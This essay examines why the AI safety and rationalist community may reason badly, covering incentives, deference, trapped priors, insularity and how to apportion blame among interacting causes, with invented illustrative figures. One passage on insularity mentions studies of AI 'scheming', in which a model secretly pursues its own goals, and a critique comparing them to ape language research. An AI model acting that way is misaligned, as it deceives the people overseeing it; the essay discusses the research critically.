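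Kulveit thinks that most people can't keep sacrificing money and status for long, so their beliefs shift until the profitable choice looks harmless or even helpful, and that intelligence only gives them better excuses. Another commenter said he could earn about ten times as much by working on AI capabilities, but turned such jobs down because he didn't want AI to kill everyone. Both can be right, because Kulveit's claim is about most people and allows for exceptions. But it is hard to credit people fairly for restraint, because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept it secret.

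### Ngo's proposed norms

Ngo wants members to discuss openly what went wrong, and to use those conversations when they decide whom to fund or work for. He proposes four habits:

- Distrust arguments that a harmful step will do good on the margin, as you would distrust an investor who calls the market a bubble but promises to sell in time.
- Choose as if many other people will make the same choice.
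- Say publicly which beliefs a big decision depends on, and admit it if they turn out to be false.
- Be willing to give up money, prestige or power.

The second habit can support either working at AI companies or refusing to. If everyone who feared AI refused, fewer people would speed up the technology, but the companies' remaining staff would care less about the danger. One commenter gave the latter as a reason to work there.

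The third is the most useful, because other people can check it without knowing what someone privately thinks. If Amodei had announced that Anthropic would not push the frontier and said what would change his mind, his employees would have known when to ask for an explanation.

In the comments, Ngo goes further and says the community should assume that people are rationalising when they justify their work by what would have happened without it, unless they have shown integrity, for example by criticising an employer. Lukas replies that this would demand too much conformity and rule out too many good plans. The rule would also make unpopular but honest views harder to defend, though Ngo hopes to encourage people to defend them. And people can rationalise with principles too, by choosing a definition of integrity that their own job satisfies.

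### Which way do the incentives push?

A critic can say that safety researchers who are calm are paid by AI companies to be calm, and that those who are alarmed are alarmed because it brings in donations. Since incentives can explain either attitude, neither attitude is evidence that incentives caused it. Anyone who blames incentives should therefore say in advance which conclusion each person's incentives favour.

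| Who | What they stand to gain | Conclusion it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Company staff with shares | Pay, promotion, a higher share price | Their company should keep building |
| Safety charities | Donations | The danger is great and their work reduces it |
| Outside researchers who need companies' help | Access to models, future jobs | Criticism should stay private |
| Writers | Attention | Something dramatic will happen soon |

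The first row predicts that few company staff will want their own company to stop. It doesn't predict that they will think AI is harmless, because someone can fear AI and still believe that their own employer should build it first. Many people at Anthropic say roughly this.

The opinions that get rewarded can also change. The former DeepMind employee says that supporting safety work gradually became good for a person's standing there, after years in which talk of extinction had been unwelcome. If researchers' opinions changed along with the rewards, that would be good evidence for the theory, especially if the evidence about AI had not changed much. But AI was improving quickly at the same time, so the effect of the rewards is hard to separate from the effect of that progress. Comparing people's views before and after they change jobs would be more informative.

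A belief can be true even when people have an incentive to hold it. The leaders of AI companies profit when people expect rapid progress, but in Todd's review their forecasts were more accurate than almost everyone else's, though slightly too optimistic.

Statements people make against their own interests are more informative. Suppose many employees of an AI company told a reporter that its strongest models were too unsafe to release. They would profit from a release, so this would count against the idea that pay and shares determine what people believe. It would fit the theory about silence better, especially if they had kept their doubts inside the company until then.

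Even then, "many" could be a small share of the staff, and worried employees might be more willing to talk to a reporter than contented ones. Talk of secret models too powerful to release may impress investors, but a call to stop training would not, so that call deserves more weight from an employee than from a charity that raises money by making it.

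## Hard questions, little feedback and one-sided reading

Even a group with no leaders, votes or shared payroll could be badly wrong about AI, because the questions are hard and the answers come late or never. Wei Dai thinks this explains more of the community's record than its critics acknowledge. Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts more weight on people's tendency to look for flaws in arguments they reject while fixing the flaws in arguments they accept.

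### Bad at strategy and philosophy

In the most upvoted comment on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, Dai wrote that Ngo had given far too little weight to how bad humans, and MIRI in particular, are at strategy and philosophy. Ngo mostly blames incentives, fear and self-deception, and he calls the early rationalist community "a beacon of intellectual clarity". Dai replied that in that period MIRI planned for a small team, with perhaps one philosopher, to build an AI that would improve itself. MIRI made that plan before AI safety offered much money or power, so neither can fully explain bad strategy.

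Dai also asked why Ngo was harder on Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007 and dismissed them for about eight years, largely because nobody with impressive credentials endorsed them. MIRI kept its own bad plan for about as long. Ngo replied that he blames Karnofsky for making a very similar mistake straight afterwards, and mostly doesn't blame him for the eight years. When Open Philanthropy began to fund AI safety, it again favoured prestige. By Ngo's figures, in 2017 it gave $30 million to OpenAI, almost $10 million to university groups and $3.75 million to MIRI, about 9% of the total for the three.

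Ngo has a point, since difficulty explains a first mistake better than a repeated one. But the funding decision was hard too. Daniel Dewey, who assessed MIRI's main line of technical research for Open Philanthropy that year, thought it had perhaps a 25% chance of applying to real AI systems and that other research looked more promising. He also counted against it its lack of support among AI researchers, which Ngo treats as the real reason for the decision. A funder that didn't care about prestige could have made the same decision based on the first two judgments.

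Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI went wrong in another way. It looked like a 3% contribution because donors had pledged a billion dollars. According to a TechCrunch report that Ngo cites, only $133 million of the pledges arrived, which made Open Philanthropy's share more than a fifth. Ngo calls this "jumping down the slippery slope", by which he means helping to bring about an outcome because it seems so inevitable that one's own contribution hardly matters. A donor who simply believed the pledges would have made the same miscalculation.

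Ngo's main objection is that Dai's case comes close to a general-purpose sceptical argument. "Humans are bad at strategy" fits any failure, and would have fitted equally well if safety researchers had all refused to work at OpenAI and that had turned out badly. It also doesn't help anyone decide what to change. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power?* quotes four ways in which Ngo thinks the community is now repeating its old mistakes. They include trying to make the US government take advanced AI much more seriously and doing "alignment research" that closely resembles capabilities work. Someone who doubts all strategies equally has no reason to drop these two first.

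Dai replied that he believes humans are generally bad at planning, but doesn't ask anyone to reject MIRI's plan for that reason. He used the belief to decide where to look for errors, and then found specific ones. He says it led him to criticise MIRI's plan when most of LessWrong supported it, and to turn down a chance to invest in Anthropic when few others did.

Dai's criticism of MIRI is on record from 2004 and holds up well. His decision not to invest in Anthropic is harder to judge, because the shares would have made him a great deal of money and people still dispute whether it was wrong to fund the company. Someone who doubts most plans will have doubted most of the plans that failed, so we would need to know how many good plans Dai doubted before crediting his method.

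Too much doubt is also harmful. When Dai argued elsewhere that alignment researchers are overconfident about philosophy, one reply warned that too much caution could prevent any progress, because every useful idea is half-baked when somebody first has it. Dai thought researchers had inherited Yudkowsky's belief that the philosophical problems in building safe AI aren't that hard. He compared AI companies, which employ almost no professional philosophers, to a company that tries to build a fusion reactor with engineers and no physicists.

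People also find it hard to apply general scepticism to themselves. Ngo admits that he accepted a job at Resolution, an alignment research organisation, without thinking carefully enough about how joining might be bad. He had often written about how incentives skew people's thinking, but says he still failed to allow for this in his own case.

### Plans that fail harmlessly

Ngo defends MIRI on the grounds that its plan failed gracefully. This is also an objection to Dai's account, which doesn't distinguish wrong plans that do little damage from wrong plans that do a lot. Another commenter said that MIRI's attempt didn't make the world's situation much worse, whereas Open Philanthropy's support for OpenAI did.

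Dai's premise strengthens this point. Suppose two plans each have a 10% chance of success. If the first fails, ten people have wasted ten years, whereas failure of the second brings dangerous AI five years sooner. The harder strategy is, the more a group should care about what happens if its plan fails. So the difficulty of the questions can excuse researchers for choosing a plan that didn't work, but not for ignoring the harm its failure could do. Dai replies that MIRI's plan looked harmless only because its research stalled early.

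A different reply is that the important decisions were not hard. One commenter under Ngo's essay suggested asking a five-year-old, who would say that you should tell the truth, not hide your views and not start a company to build the thing you fear. In the commenter's view, the elaborate reasoning of effective altruists and safety researchers has done no better than these rules. The rules cover some of the cases Ngo complains about, but they help less with the questions that prompted the comment, such as whether people who fear AI should refuse to use ChatGPT, or dismiss superintelligence as hype in the hope of bursting an investment bubble. Dismissing it as hype would break the rule about telling the truth, but it might slow AI down.

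### Why difficulty is the baseline

Dai has warned for several years that AI may be unusually bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, because both lack the quick, easily obtained feedback that training often depends on. People learn from feedback too. A programmer finds out within seconds that her code doesn't run, but a person who chose a strategy for AI safety in 2013 may still not know whether it was good.

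Even without pressure to please a boss or protect a grant, experts with plenty of data can stay wrong for a long time. Rif A. Saurous was a graduate student at MIT from 1997 to 2002, in a laboratory that studied how machines and brains learn. He recalls that its members more or less dismissed neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. They were friendly with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and saw his impressive results, but whenever they tried to reproduce his work, their networks failed to train. They concluded that other methods were better because the theory was cleaner and the training easier, and they let each reason reinforce the other. About ten years later, faster hardware and other researchers' results proved them wrong.

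Any social explanation therefore has to account for mistakes that the questions alone would not have caused. Suppose that equally able people working alone, with nothing to gain from either answer, would get 60 of 100 strategic questions wrong, and the community gets 65 wrong. Its social life has then added a net five mistakes. A critic who finds signs of deference in 50 of the 65 mistakes might blame deference for all 50. But if people defer just as often when they are right, the critic would also find signs of it in about 27 of the 35 correct answers.

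Nobody knows the real figure corresponding to the 60. A small difference could also hide large effects that mostly cancel out, for instance if deference caused 20 mistakes and prevented 15. But the comparison shows why a convincing story about one failure isn't enough. Other groups have also done badly on questions about AI, including the academic researchers who expected much slower progress in mathematics than has occurred.

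Difficulty is a weaker explanation for why so many people made the same mistake. If a question has five plausible answers and people work on it separately, their errors should spread over the four wrong ones. When nearly everyone picks the same wrong answer, they were probably influencing each other or relying on the same misleading evidence. Both were true of the MIT laboratory, where members worked together and all saw the same failed experiments. A lack of feedback also makes other causes more harmful, because a false belief that spreads by deference can last for decades if nothing contradicts it.

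### How a prior gets trapped

A prior is what somebody believes before seeing new evidence. A trapped prior is a belief that contrary evidence cannot shift, because the belief shapes how the person interprets the evidence. Scott Alexander introduced the idea with the example of someone who is terrified of dogs. Meeting a calm dog ought to make her slightly less afraid, but her fear is so strong that she experiences even this dog as frightening and remembers the meeting as another frightening one.

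One of Alexander's readers suggested how this could happen without any strange psychology. Suppose a woman who fears dogs has judged 99 of the last 100 she met to be dangerous, so she expects the next one to be dangerous with 99% probability. It wags its tail, which we can assume is four times as likely if a dog is safe. The odds of danger fall from 99 to 1 to 99 to 4, or about 96%. She still runs away, which is sensible at 96%. Her mistake is to remember the dog simply as "dangerous". That raises her record to 100 out of 101, or 99.01%, so she becomes more afraid after seeing evidence of safety. Counting the dog as 0.96 of a dangerous dog would have lowered her average slightly, to 98.97%.

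Another reader objected that correct reasoning never works like this, since a strong prior can make an update small but can't reverse its direction. She suspected that people with stuck beliefs shield part of their mind from the evidence, often because the alternative is too frightening to consider. She noticed that her own beliefs loosened after a long, quiet camping trip, which a simple filing error wouldn't explain.

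Someone who hears a report that contradicts one of their beliefs can reasonably become less confident in the belief, in the source, or in both. Two careful people who trust different sources can therefore disagree more after hearing the same news.

### Shah's four mechanisms

Shah applied the idea to LessWrong in September 2025, during an argument about a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that if anyone builds superintelligence with methods or understanding remotely like today's, every human will die. In *The title is reasonable*, Raemon (2025) defended the book against people who found its title irresponsible. Shah commented that he had given up on the forum's group epistemology, and at first blamed the forum's taste for sensational claims. Raemon, who works on the site, suggested tribal loyalty as a cause and said many people treated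 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as "two monkey chieftains" to rally around.

Shah then changed his mind about the main cause. He still thought that sensationalism and tribalism were serious, but he now ranked trapped priors above both. He described four ways in which an honest reader can get stuck:

- A post from your own side fits what you believe, so you don't notice its bad steps. A post from the other side reaches a conclusion you think is wrong, so you go looking for the step that failed.
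- When you do notice a gap in your own side's argument, you know how to fill it. You don't know how to fill a gap in the other side's argument, so it looks fatal.
- When somebody raises a good objection, you adjust your position slightly to avoid it, and never ask whether you should now be less confident overall.
- The two sides have different standards, so the other side really does make more mistakes by yours. Shah's tentative guess was that pessimists about AI care more about precise wording and valid steps, while optimists care more about an argument's general thrust.

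The first two effects multiply each other. Suppose each side's posts contain 20 serious gaps. A reader notices 5 on her own side and 15 on the other, then works out how to fill 4 of the 5 and 3 of the 15. She is left with one unfilled gap on her side and twelve on the other, although the posts were equally good. She could list all twelve accurately, so neither she nor her friends would suspect bias.

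Some of this is reasonable, since anyone shown a proof that 1 = 2 should be confident that it contains an error and look for it. But a reader who searches harder because she expects an error makes a mistake if she then treats finding one as new evidence for her view. Shah thinks nearly all reasoning contains steps that don't strictly follow, so a determined search will almost always find one.

### One book review, read from two sides

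Shah's best example is Clara Collier's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book in *Asterisk*. He says she wrongly thought their argument depended on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so quickly that it goes from manageable to overwhelming almost at once. Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would lose even without one, so a reader who agrees with them can mark the review "incorrect" and move on.

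Shah saw the same mistake and immediately corrected for it, reading Collier as saying that the book's arguments don't justify confidence in disaster unless AI improves very fast. Speed matters because if AI became dangerous over several years, researchers could watch weaker systems misbehave and correct their methods, but if it took a week, they would have to succeed at the first attempt. This objection still applies even though Collier misdescribed what the authors believe.

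*Contra Collier on IABIED* is a detailed reply by a rationalist who found Collier's review disappointing. Shah says the rationalist guessed at why Collier thought the explosion mattered but didn't get to the repaired objection. The rationalist also thought two other reviews had done a reasonable job of probing their disagreements with the book, so the disappointment wasn't simply hostility to critics.

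Shah is also an example of his own theory. He hadn't read the book, but said he knew its authors' arguments well enough to predict its contents. His repair of Collier's claim came easily, and it turned the claim into a position he already held. The repaired claim may still be the better argument, but the ease of the repair isn't evidence that it is.

Shah's second example involved the philosopher Will MacAskill, who also criticised the book. MacAskill quoted a summary of Yudkowsky's view, according to which people can't learn anything about alignment by experimenting before the first AI that could defeat them exists. Shah thinks Yudkowsky's view is that they can't learn *enough*. A supporter of Yudkowsky can correct the summary, feel that the objection has failed, and never ask how much people could learn from the experiments. Shah didn't know whether MacAskill's critics had done this, but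 he thought people often do.

The two sides also defend different numbers. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that nobody can be more than 90% sure that a race to superintelligence will end well, which leaves at least a 10% chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book's claim is much stronger than that, and that he had been arguing against the stronger claim. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a similar complaint under Raemon's post. He thought it unreasonable to put the risk above 98%, but found a risk above 20% easy to defend and high enough to support many of the book's conclusions. Supporters who argue successfully for 10% can therefore believe they have defended 98%.

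The same thread contains evidence against Shah. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objected that Raemon was defending a narrower claim than Yudkowsky and Soares meant to make. Raemon partly agreed and decided to revise the post. Greenblatt also hoped that AI systems somewhat smarter than humans could do much of the safety research, and imagined a million of them each working for the equivalent of 100 years. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, doubted that anyone could get that much work out of them without slowing AI development. Greenblatt admitted that he hadn't analysed the question properly and expected to end up thinking the risk was higher. When he made a rough estimate using 100,000 systems and 20 years each, Habryka pointed out that this was a fiftieth of the work he had first imagined.

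These people disagreed about a lot and still changed one another's views within days. But they are among the forum's most engaged writers, and Greenblatt was responding to a question about quantities, which is easier to settle than whether a philosophical argument works. The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament argued for months and mostly kept their views. We would expect that if their priors were trapped, but also if they found the other side's arguments weak.

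Shah's ranking of these mechanisms above tribal loyalty remains an informed guess. He picked the examples himself, and he acknowledged that Raemon, who lives among the people concerned, had seen more of their social behaviour. The mechanisms also aren't entirely separate from loyalty, because people must have a side before they can read in its favour. Shah thinks loyalty matters less because people on both sides can explain their evidence in detail, which they couldn't do if they were only following a leader. This rules out pure imitation, but people could still choose a side out of loyalty and learn the evidence afterwards.

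### A field that reviews its own work

People who can't see the flaws in their own side's arguments need others to find them. Celia Ford argues in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that the field has too few people in a position to do this. For a long time, most academics treated its concerns as fringe, and universities could not afford to train the most advanced models. So safety researchers set up their own training programmes, funders and places to publish, which avoided academia's delays but also lost its checks.

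Speed was a large part of the appeal. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Ford that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Hiring people one knows also saves time. Alex Altair, who was hiring for a research team, said it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

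David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has listed reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in the usual places. They say they don't know how to write such papers, they are too busy, and everyone they want to talk to already works with them. The last reason is the most worrying, because colleagues who chose the same project are likely to miss the same flaws.

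Ford gives two examples of what can go wrong. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, keep reinventing known methods because they don't engage with mainstream research. A group of researchers has compared studies of AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape language research of 50 years ago, when scientists who hoped to find language in apes read too much into what the animals did. The researchers note that a small, overlapping set of authors, who already expected very powerful AI soon, wrote most of the scheming papers.

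The first example is mainly a waste of effort. The second could produce false beliefs, although the comparison is a warning, not proof that the scheming results are wrong. Company review can also distort the evidence in the opposite direction. A former OpenAI researcher told Ford that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

Ford discloses that Transformer gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, the field's largest donor. Her article criticises that donor's circle, so the funding gives us no reason to think she exaggerated.

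Some readers who replied to Transformer disagreed with Ford. One thought that most of the criticism was a few years out of date, and doubted that a fair comparison would show academia to be less insular. Another said that most participants in MATS, a leading training programme, publish at a main conference. The same reader said that the British government's AI Security Institute had run a £15 million grant scheme to involve academics, and had received enough good applications to spend twice as much. A reader who runs a safety programme agreed with Ford, and said the field spends too little time checking its reasoning and assumptions. Neither Ford nor her critics measured how often outsiders catch mistakes in either field.

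### Would academic rules help?

Shah suggested borrowing two habits from academia. One is peer review, or more broadly an agreed standard of evidence that a claim must meet before people treat it as established. As a doctoral student, he was irritated that reviewers so often ignored purely conceptual arguments. He later saw some sense in it, because a field that insists on methods that have worked before will miss some truths but be much harder to fool with a clever argument.

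Suppose there are 100 persuasive arguments, and 20 of them are sound. A forum that judges arguments by persuasiveness might accept 18 of the sound ones and 40 of the others, so 31% of the arguments it accepts are sound. Strict reviewers might accept 6 sound arguments and 2 unsound ones. That raises the share to 75%, but they also reject 14 sound arguments.

Noosphere89 replied to Shah that this was a bad trade because reviewers catch fewer problems than people think. Noosphere89 also argued that science advances when its best theories become prominent, so funders are better placed than reviewers to stop bad theories from getting too much attention. Ngo makes a related complaint in his essay, that modern researchers must defend their work one paper at a time, which draws them towards whatever is easiest to prove, whereas Newton and Darwin developed their ideas in books and letters. Until recently,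 for example, most theorists of reinforcement learning studied problems so simple that a table could list every situation, which taught them little about the complicated problems that matter in practice.

Which side is right depends on whether anyone can discard the 40 bad arguments later. In a field with good experiments, accepting too many ideas does little harm, because the bad ones soon fail. Arguments about superintelligence may go untested for years, which favours Shah's caution. But reviewers face the same lack of evidence. They could ask for better statistics in a study of scheming, but they have no data on how likely a superintelligence is to kill its makers, and might reject every paper on the subject. Review also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads a paper closely. Ford reports that overworked academics increasingly use ChatGPT to write their reviews, and more than 100 people gave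 feedback on *AI 2027* before publication, but its forecasting model still contained errors.

Shah also suggested an easier change, which was to let a few people who are more optimistic about AI help choose the posts that LessWrong promotes. He thinks the same one-sided reading biases the current choices. Noosphere89 agreed with the proposal. It would give the optimists' best arguments a larger audience, but it would help only if pessimists read them fairly. Raemon proposed rewarding people who present the other side's case without provoking a fight.

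The other academic habit Shah recommended is discouraging influential people from giving opinions outside their field. He thinks LessWrong's writers underestimate how much details matter, and that specialists are more likely to have studied them. Noosphere89 agreed with this too. But no existing field covers whether AI will kill everyone, which involves computer science, economics, politics and philosophy. A rule based on credentials would also have excluded titotal, the physicist who exposed the flaws in the *AI 2027* model without claiming any expertise in AI. Requiring people to have worked through the details would have let titotal speak while still excluding anyone who praised or dismissed the forecast without looking at how it worked.

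## What it means to say that one cause matters most

People who criticise the community's reasoning often rank the causes. Rohin Shah ranks trapped priors above tribal loyalty, and Wei Dai thinks Richard Ngo gives too little weight to how bad people are at strategy. But "matters most" has at least four meanings. It can mean that the cause was present most often, that it explains why some groups do worse than others, that removing it would do the most good, or that it started the chain of events.

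### Four questions with different answers

Imagine that an AI company pays for one research group and a charity pays for another. Each group makes 100 forecasts. The company's group gets 60 wrong and the charity's gets 40 wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

All 100 mistakes show signs of one-sided reading, so it was present most often. But the forecasters read just as one-sidedly when they were right, and fairer reading would have prevented only 5 mistakes. The groups differ only in who pays them, so money explains the 20-mistake gap between them. Both groups also defer to the same famous forecaster, and without that deference each would have made 25 fewer mistakes. Removing deference would therefore prevent the most mistakes, although deference explains none of the gap. The deference began when both groups' founders hired a few of the forecaster's admirers, who taught everyone else to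 rely on him. Selection was therefore the earliest cause, but those employees have since left, and hiring differently now would prevent none of the mistakes.

Some of the real disagreement may be of this kind. Habryka mainly wanted to know why a few small groups became extreme when most did not, which is a question about differences. Ngo wants norms that would stop the community from repeating its mistakes, so he cares about which causes can be removed. Dai points to a weakness that he thinks underlies bad plans in general. All three could be partly right, though Ngo and Dai also disagree about facts, such as how long MIRI planned to build the AI itself.

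People also tend to blame whichever cause acted last. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) gives the example of someone who flips a switch and thinks of the switch as what turned on the light, although the light also needed power, wiring and a working bulb. Similarly, it is easier to blame a researcher who kept quiet at a crucial meeting than the earlier hiring decisions that left her without allies.

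### Causes that everyone shares

In an example that Rothman and Greenland retell, chickens get yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. One farmer keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn. Only one strain gets yellow legs, so he blames the genes. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain and feeds some of the birds white corn. Only the birds on yellow corn get yellow legs, so she blames the diet. Each farmer has noticed only the cause that varies on their own farm.

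A survey of LessWrong's readers would have the first farmer's problem. Nearly all of them can see running vote totals, and they all face the same hard questions with little feedback. If those conditions harmed everyone's judgment equally, comparing readers would not reveal the harm. The survey would instead pick out factors that differ between readers, such as their employer or temperament.

The same problem affects a claim in Asterisk's article on rationalist cults, where several interviewees said that the Sequences provide the raw material for a cult. They may be right, but many rationalists have read the Sequences and never joined a strange group, so the Sequences alone can't explain why some rationalists joined one and others didn't. To see the Sequences' effect on rationalists in general, we would have to compare rationalists who have read them with similar people who haven't.

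A strong cause can also look weak within a group. Marmot's *Economic and social determinants of disease* reports that in a study of British civil servants, age, smoking and job level together explained only 7% of the variation between individuals in deaths from lung cancer, yet 95% of those who died of it were smokers. Most smokers don't die of lung cancer, so knowing that someone smokes is a poor way to predict whether they will, but few people in the study died of it without smoking. Similarly, a finding that conformity explained only 7% of the variation in members' accuracy would not show that conformity was harmless.

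### When two causes work together

Suppose that deference and career incentives affect how often a group gets important judgments wrong. These error rates are also invented:

| | No career incentives | Career incentives |
|---|---|---|
| **No deference** | 10% | 15% |
| **Deference** | 20% | 50% |

The causes could easily do more damage together than their separate effects would suggest, which is called interaction. For example, if people defer to a leader but have nothing to lose by objecting, they spread the leader's mistake until somebody notices it and objects. If their jobs also depend on the leader's goodwill, those who notice keep quiet and the mistake goes uncorrected.

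Suppose a group with neither cause gets 10% of its judgments wrong, and a group with both deference and incentives gets 50% wrong. Removing only deference from the second group would cut its error rate to 15%, which is 35 percentage points lower. Removing only incentives would cut it to 20%, which is 30 points lower. These reductions add up to 65 points, but the two causes together raised the error rate by only 40.

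Suppose the group makes 50 mistakes in 100 judgments. Of those mistakes, 10 would have happened anyway, 10 needed only deference, 5 needed only incentives, and 25 needed both. Removing either cause would prevent those 25, so adding the effects of the two causes counts them twice.

A critic could therefore truthfully blame deference for 70% of the group's mistakes (35 out of 50), and another could truthfully blame incentives for 60%. The figures can add up to more than 100% because one mistake can have several causes. Some medical researchers have overlooked this. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health suggested that exposures at work caused up to 40% of cancer. Critics replied that this was too high because smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cases. Rothman and Greenland call this reply fallacious, because one case of cancer can have several causes,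 although the 40% could still have been too high for other reasons. Krieger (2017), in *Health Equity and the Fallacy of Treating Causes of Population Health*, notes that people still force the causes of health to add up to 100%, some 80 years after the first clear refutations.

People readily rank causes that may depend on each other, as an exchange under *What just happened?* shows. One commenter said that having one major funder had strongly distorted AI alignment research. Another replied that the problem was less the single funder than its strong agenda, which conflicted with that of the field's founders. But a funder with a strong agenda and only 2% of the money could not have steered the field much, and a dominant funder that let researchers choose their own projects would have had less reason to steer it.

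### Dividing the blame

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the earnings of people who work together, is a standard way to make the shares add up. To calculate it, we add the causes one at a time, record how much each raises the error rate when added, and average each cause's results over every possible order.

With two causes there are only two orders. If deference comes first, it raises the error rate from 10% to 20%, which is 10 points. If it comes second, it raises the rate from 15% to 50%, which is 35 points. Incentives add 5 points if they come first and 30 if they come second. The averages are

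deference: (10 + 35) / 2 = 22.5

incentives: (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5

These add up to 40, as they should. The method gives each cause the 10 or 5 points that it produced alone, plus half of the 25 points that needed both. The error rates don't show that half is the right share.

Other methods divide the same 40 points differently. *Explaining Algorithmic Fairness Through Fairness-Aware Causal Path Decomposition* (2021) suggests that it can be reasonable to count only the orders that fit what we know about which cause comes first. Mason and Tu (2008), in *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects*, also divide a total by sequence. If we add incentives first, they get 5 points and deference gets 35. If we add deference first, it gets 10 and incentives get 30, so the ranking reverses although no error rate has changed. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures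 Using Aggregate Data* leaves the joint effect undivided and gives each combination of causes its own weight, which here would mean 10 points for deference alone, 5 for incentives alone and 25 for the two together.

The mathematical argument for the Shapley value is that it is the only method that meets four conditions. *Why did the distribution change?* (2021) presents these as standards of fairness. Two of them are that the shares must add up to the total and that two players who contribute the same amount to every team must get equal shares. These rules are sensible for business partners dividing a profit, but fairness is not a consideration when dividing an effect between deference and incentives, so the split is a convention rather than a finding about the group.

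Anyone who wants to improve the group needs to know that removing deference saves 35 points, that removing incentives saves 30, and what drawbacks each change would have. They can ignore the split. They also need to say what "removing" means. Levine (2006), in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, argues that better statistics can't settle this, and that researchers have to discuss specific interventions and their likely consequences. For instance, hiding authors' names would make it harder to defer to famous writers, but it would also make it harder to tell who knows the subject.

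The largest cause may not be the best one to work on. *Disease proportions attributable to environment* warns that the share of a disease due to some cause does not show how preventable that cause is, and that people wrongly use such shares to rank causes. The difficulty of the questions, for example, may well account for more of the community's mistakes than anything else, but nobody can make the future of AI easy to predict.

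### How one cause can produce another

So far the two causes have been separate, but in practice one cause may lead to another. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell (2020) discuss this problem for strokes in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*. A better diet can prevent some strokes directly and others by lowering blood pressure, so a calculation that holds blood pressure fixed would miss part of the benefit.

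The same correction changes the result in the invented example. Suppose that in half of the group's judgments, people defer only because their careers reward it. Removing the incentives would also remove that deference. The error rate would be 10% in those judgments and 20% in the rest, for an average of 15%. It would therefore fall by 35 points instead of 30, the same amount as if deference were removed.

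One plausible chain of causes in the community begins with selection. In the imaginary field of 116 people described earlier, recruitment raised agreement with an argument from 20% to 86%. A sceptic who joins the field meets 100 believers and 15 other sceptics.

That much agreement can make dissent risky, because a sceptic would be contradicting most of her possible friends, colleagues and employers. Some sceptics then keep quiet. Objections often reveal who accepted a belief without checking the reasons, since those people may not be able to answer. If nobody objects, a newcomer can't tell the believers who checked the argument from those who deferred to others. The agreement looks like 100 independent judgments, which may attract more people who are inclined to agree.

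Some links in this chain have better support than others. Selective recruitment necessarily raises agreement. Experiments and models of conformity support the idea that agreement discourages dissent, but critics such as titotal have received many upvotes on the forum, so dissent isn't always penalized there. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's account of his own career shows that deference can stay hidden for years, but it doesn't show that fear of dissent kept it hidden.

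The causes could also run in the opposite order. Deference to a few thinkers could produce the agreement, or hostility to dissent could cause the selection by driving out sceptics. We would need to know which change came first, and if the causes form a loop, there may be no useful starting point. But we could break the loop without knowing where it started. If sceptics could object without risking their jobs, they could expose deference regardless of its cause.

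### When "many causes" explains nothing

A critic may object that an account with this many causes can never be proved wrong. If a mistake doesn't look like deference, the account's defenders can call it conformity, and if nobody was under pressure, they can blame selection or the difficulty of the question.

The history of groupthink shows how a proposed cause can become too broad to explain anything. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the idea in 1971 to explain disasters such as the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He proposed that close-knit groups under stress seek agreement so strongly that they stop thinking critically. His theory listed several preconditions, eight symptoms and a set of defects in decision-making, and he insisted that practically all the symptoms had to be present. Aldag (2022) complains in *Groupthink* that some people now use the word for any group process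 that comes before a bad decision. If the word is used that way, every bad group decision counts as groupthink, and calling a decision groupthink doesn't explain why it was bad.

Janis's own version of the theory made testable predictions, and many failed. In 2000 Won-Woo Park tested 23 of them in an experiment where people role-played a group decision. Two received support, and seven came out significantly in the opposite direction. Park concluded that the theory was "only partially correct", which Aldag, a critic of the theory for decades, considers far too kind. A defender could fairly reply that role-play doesn't produce the stress of a real crisis, but rejecting every feasible test would make the theory untestable.

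An account of the community's reasoning can become just as flexible. The seven proposed causes are deference, copied votes, conformity, selection, incentives, hard questions and one-sided reading. Each can be present or absent, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. If each combination may have its own error rate, the account has 128 numbers to adjust and could fit almost any record. If the effects of the causes add up, it has only eight numbers to adjust, a starting rate and one for each cause.

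The simpler account takes a risk. In the invented example, it would predict an error rate of 10 + 10 + 5 = 25% for a group with both deference and incentives, so a rate of 50% would refute it. Someone could then propose an interaction, but that also has to rule something out:

- If deference does most of its damage when careers are at stake, people who defer but have no career in the field should make far fewer mistakes than employees who defer.
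- If agreement makes dissent costly, people should disagree more when they are anonymous, especially on questions where nearly everyone seems to agree.
- If deference pulls people towards a leader's view and incentives pull them towards their employer's, the account should say in advance which will win when the two conflict.

The list of causes also has to stay fixed while people test it. In *What just happened?*, Ngo mocks arguments about overhangs for relying on a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which the supposed limit on progress was always whatever nobody in AI safety had started working on yet. An account of group reasoning fails in the same way if its defenders answer each failed prediction by adding another cause.

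## Tests that would tell the causes apart

Most of the evidence so far fits several causes. If nearly everyone on a forum agrees, they may be deferring, copying or conforming, or the forum may have attracted people who already agreed. Researchers can separate the causes by looking for something that one cause predicts and its main rivals don't.

| Cause | What we should see if it matters | Why its main rivals don't predict this |
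|---|---|---|
| Deference | People's independent impressions vary more than the beliefs they state | Selection would make the impressions alike too |
| Information cascades | A random early vote changes a comment's final score | Deference depends on the author, who is the same either way |
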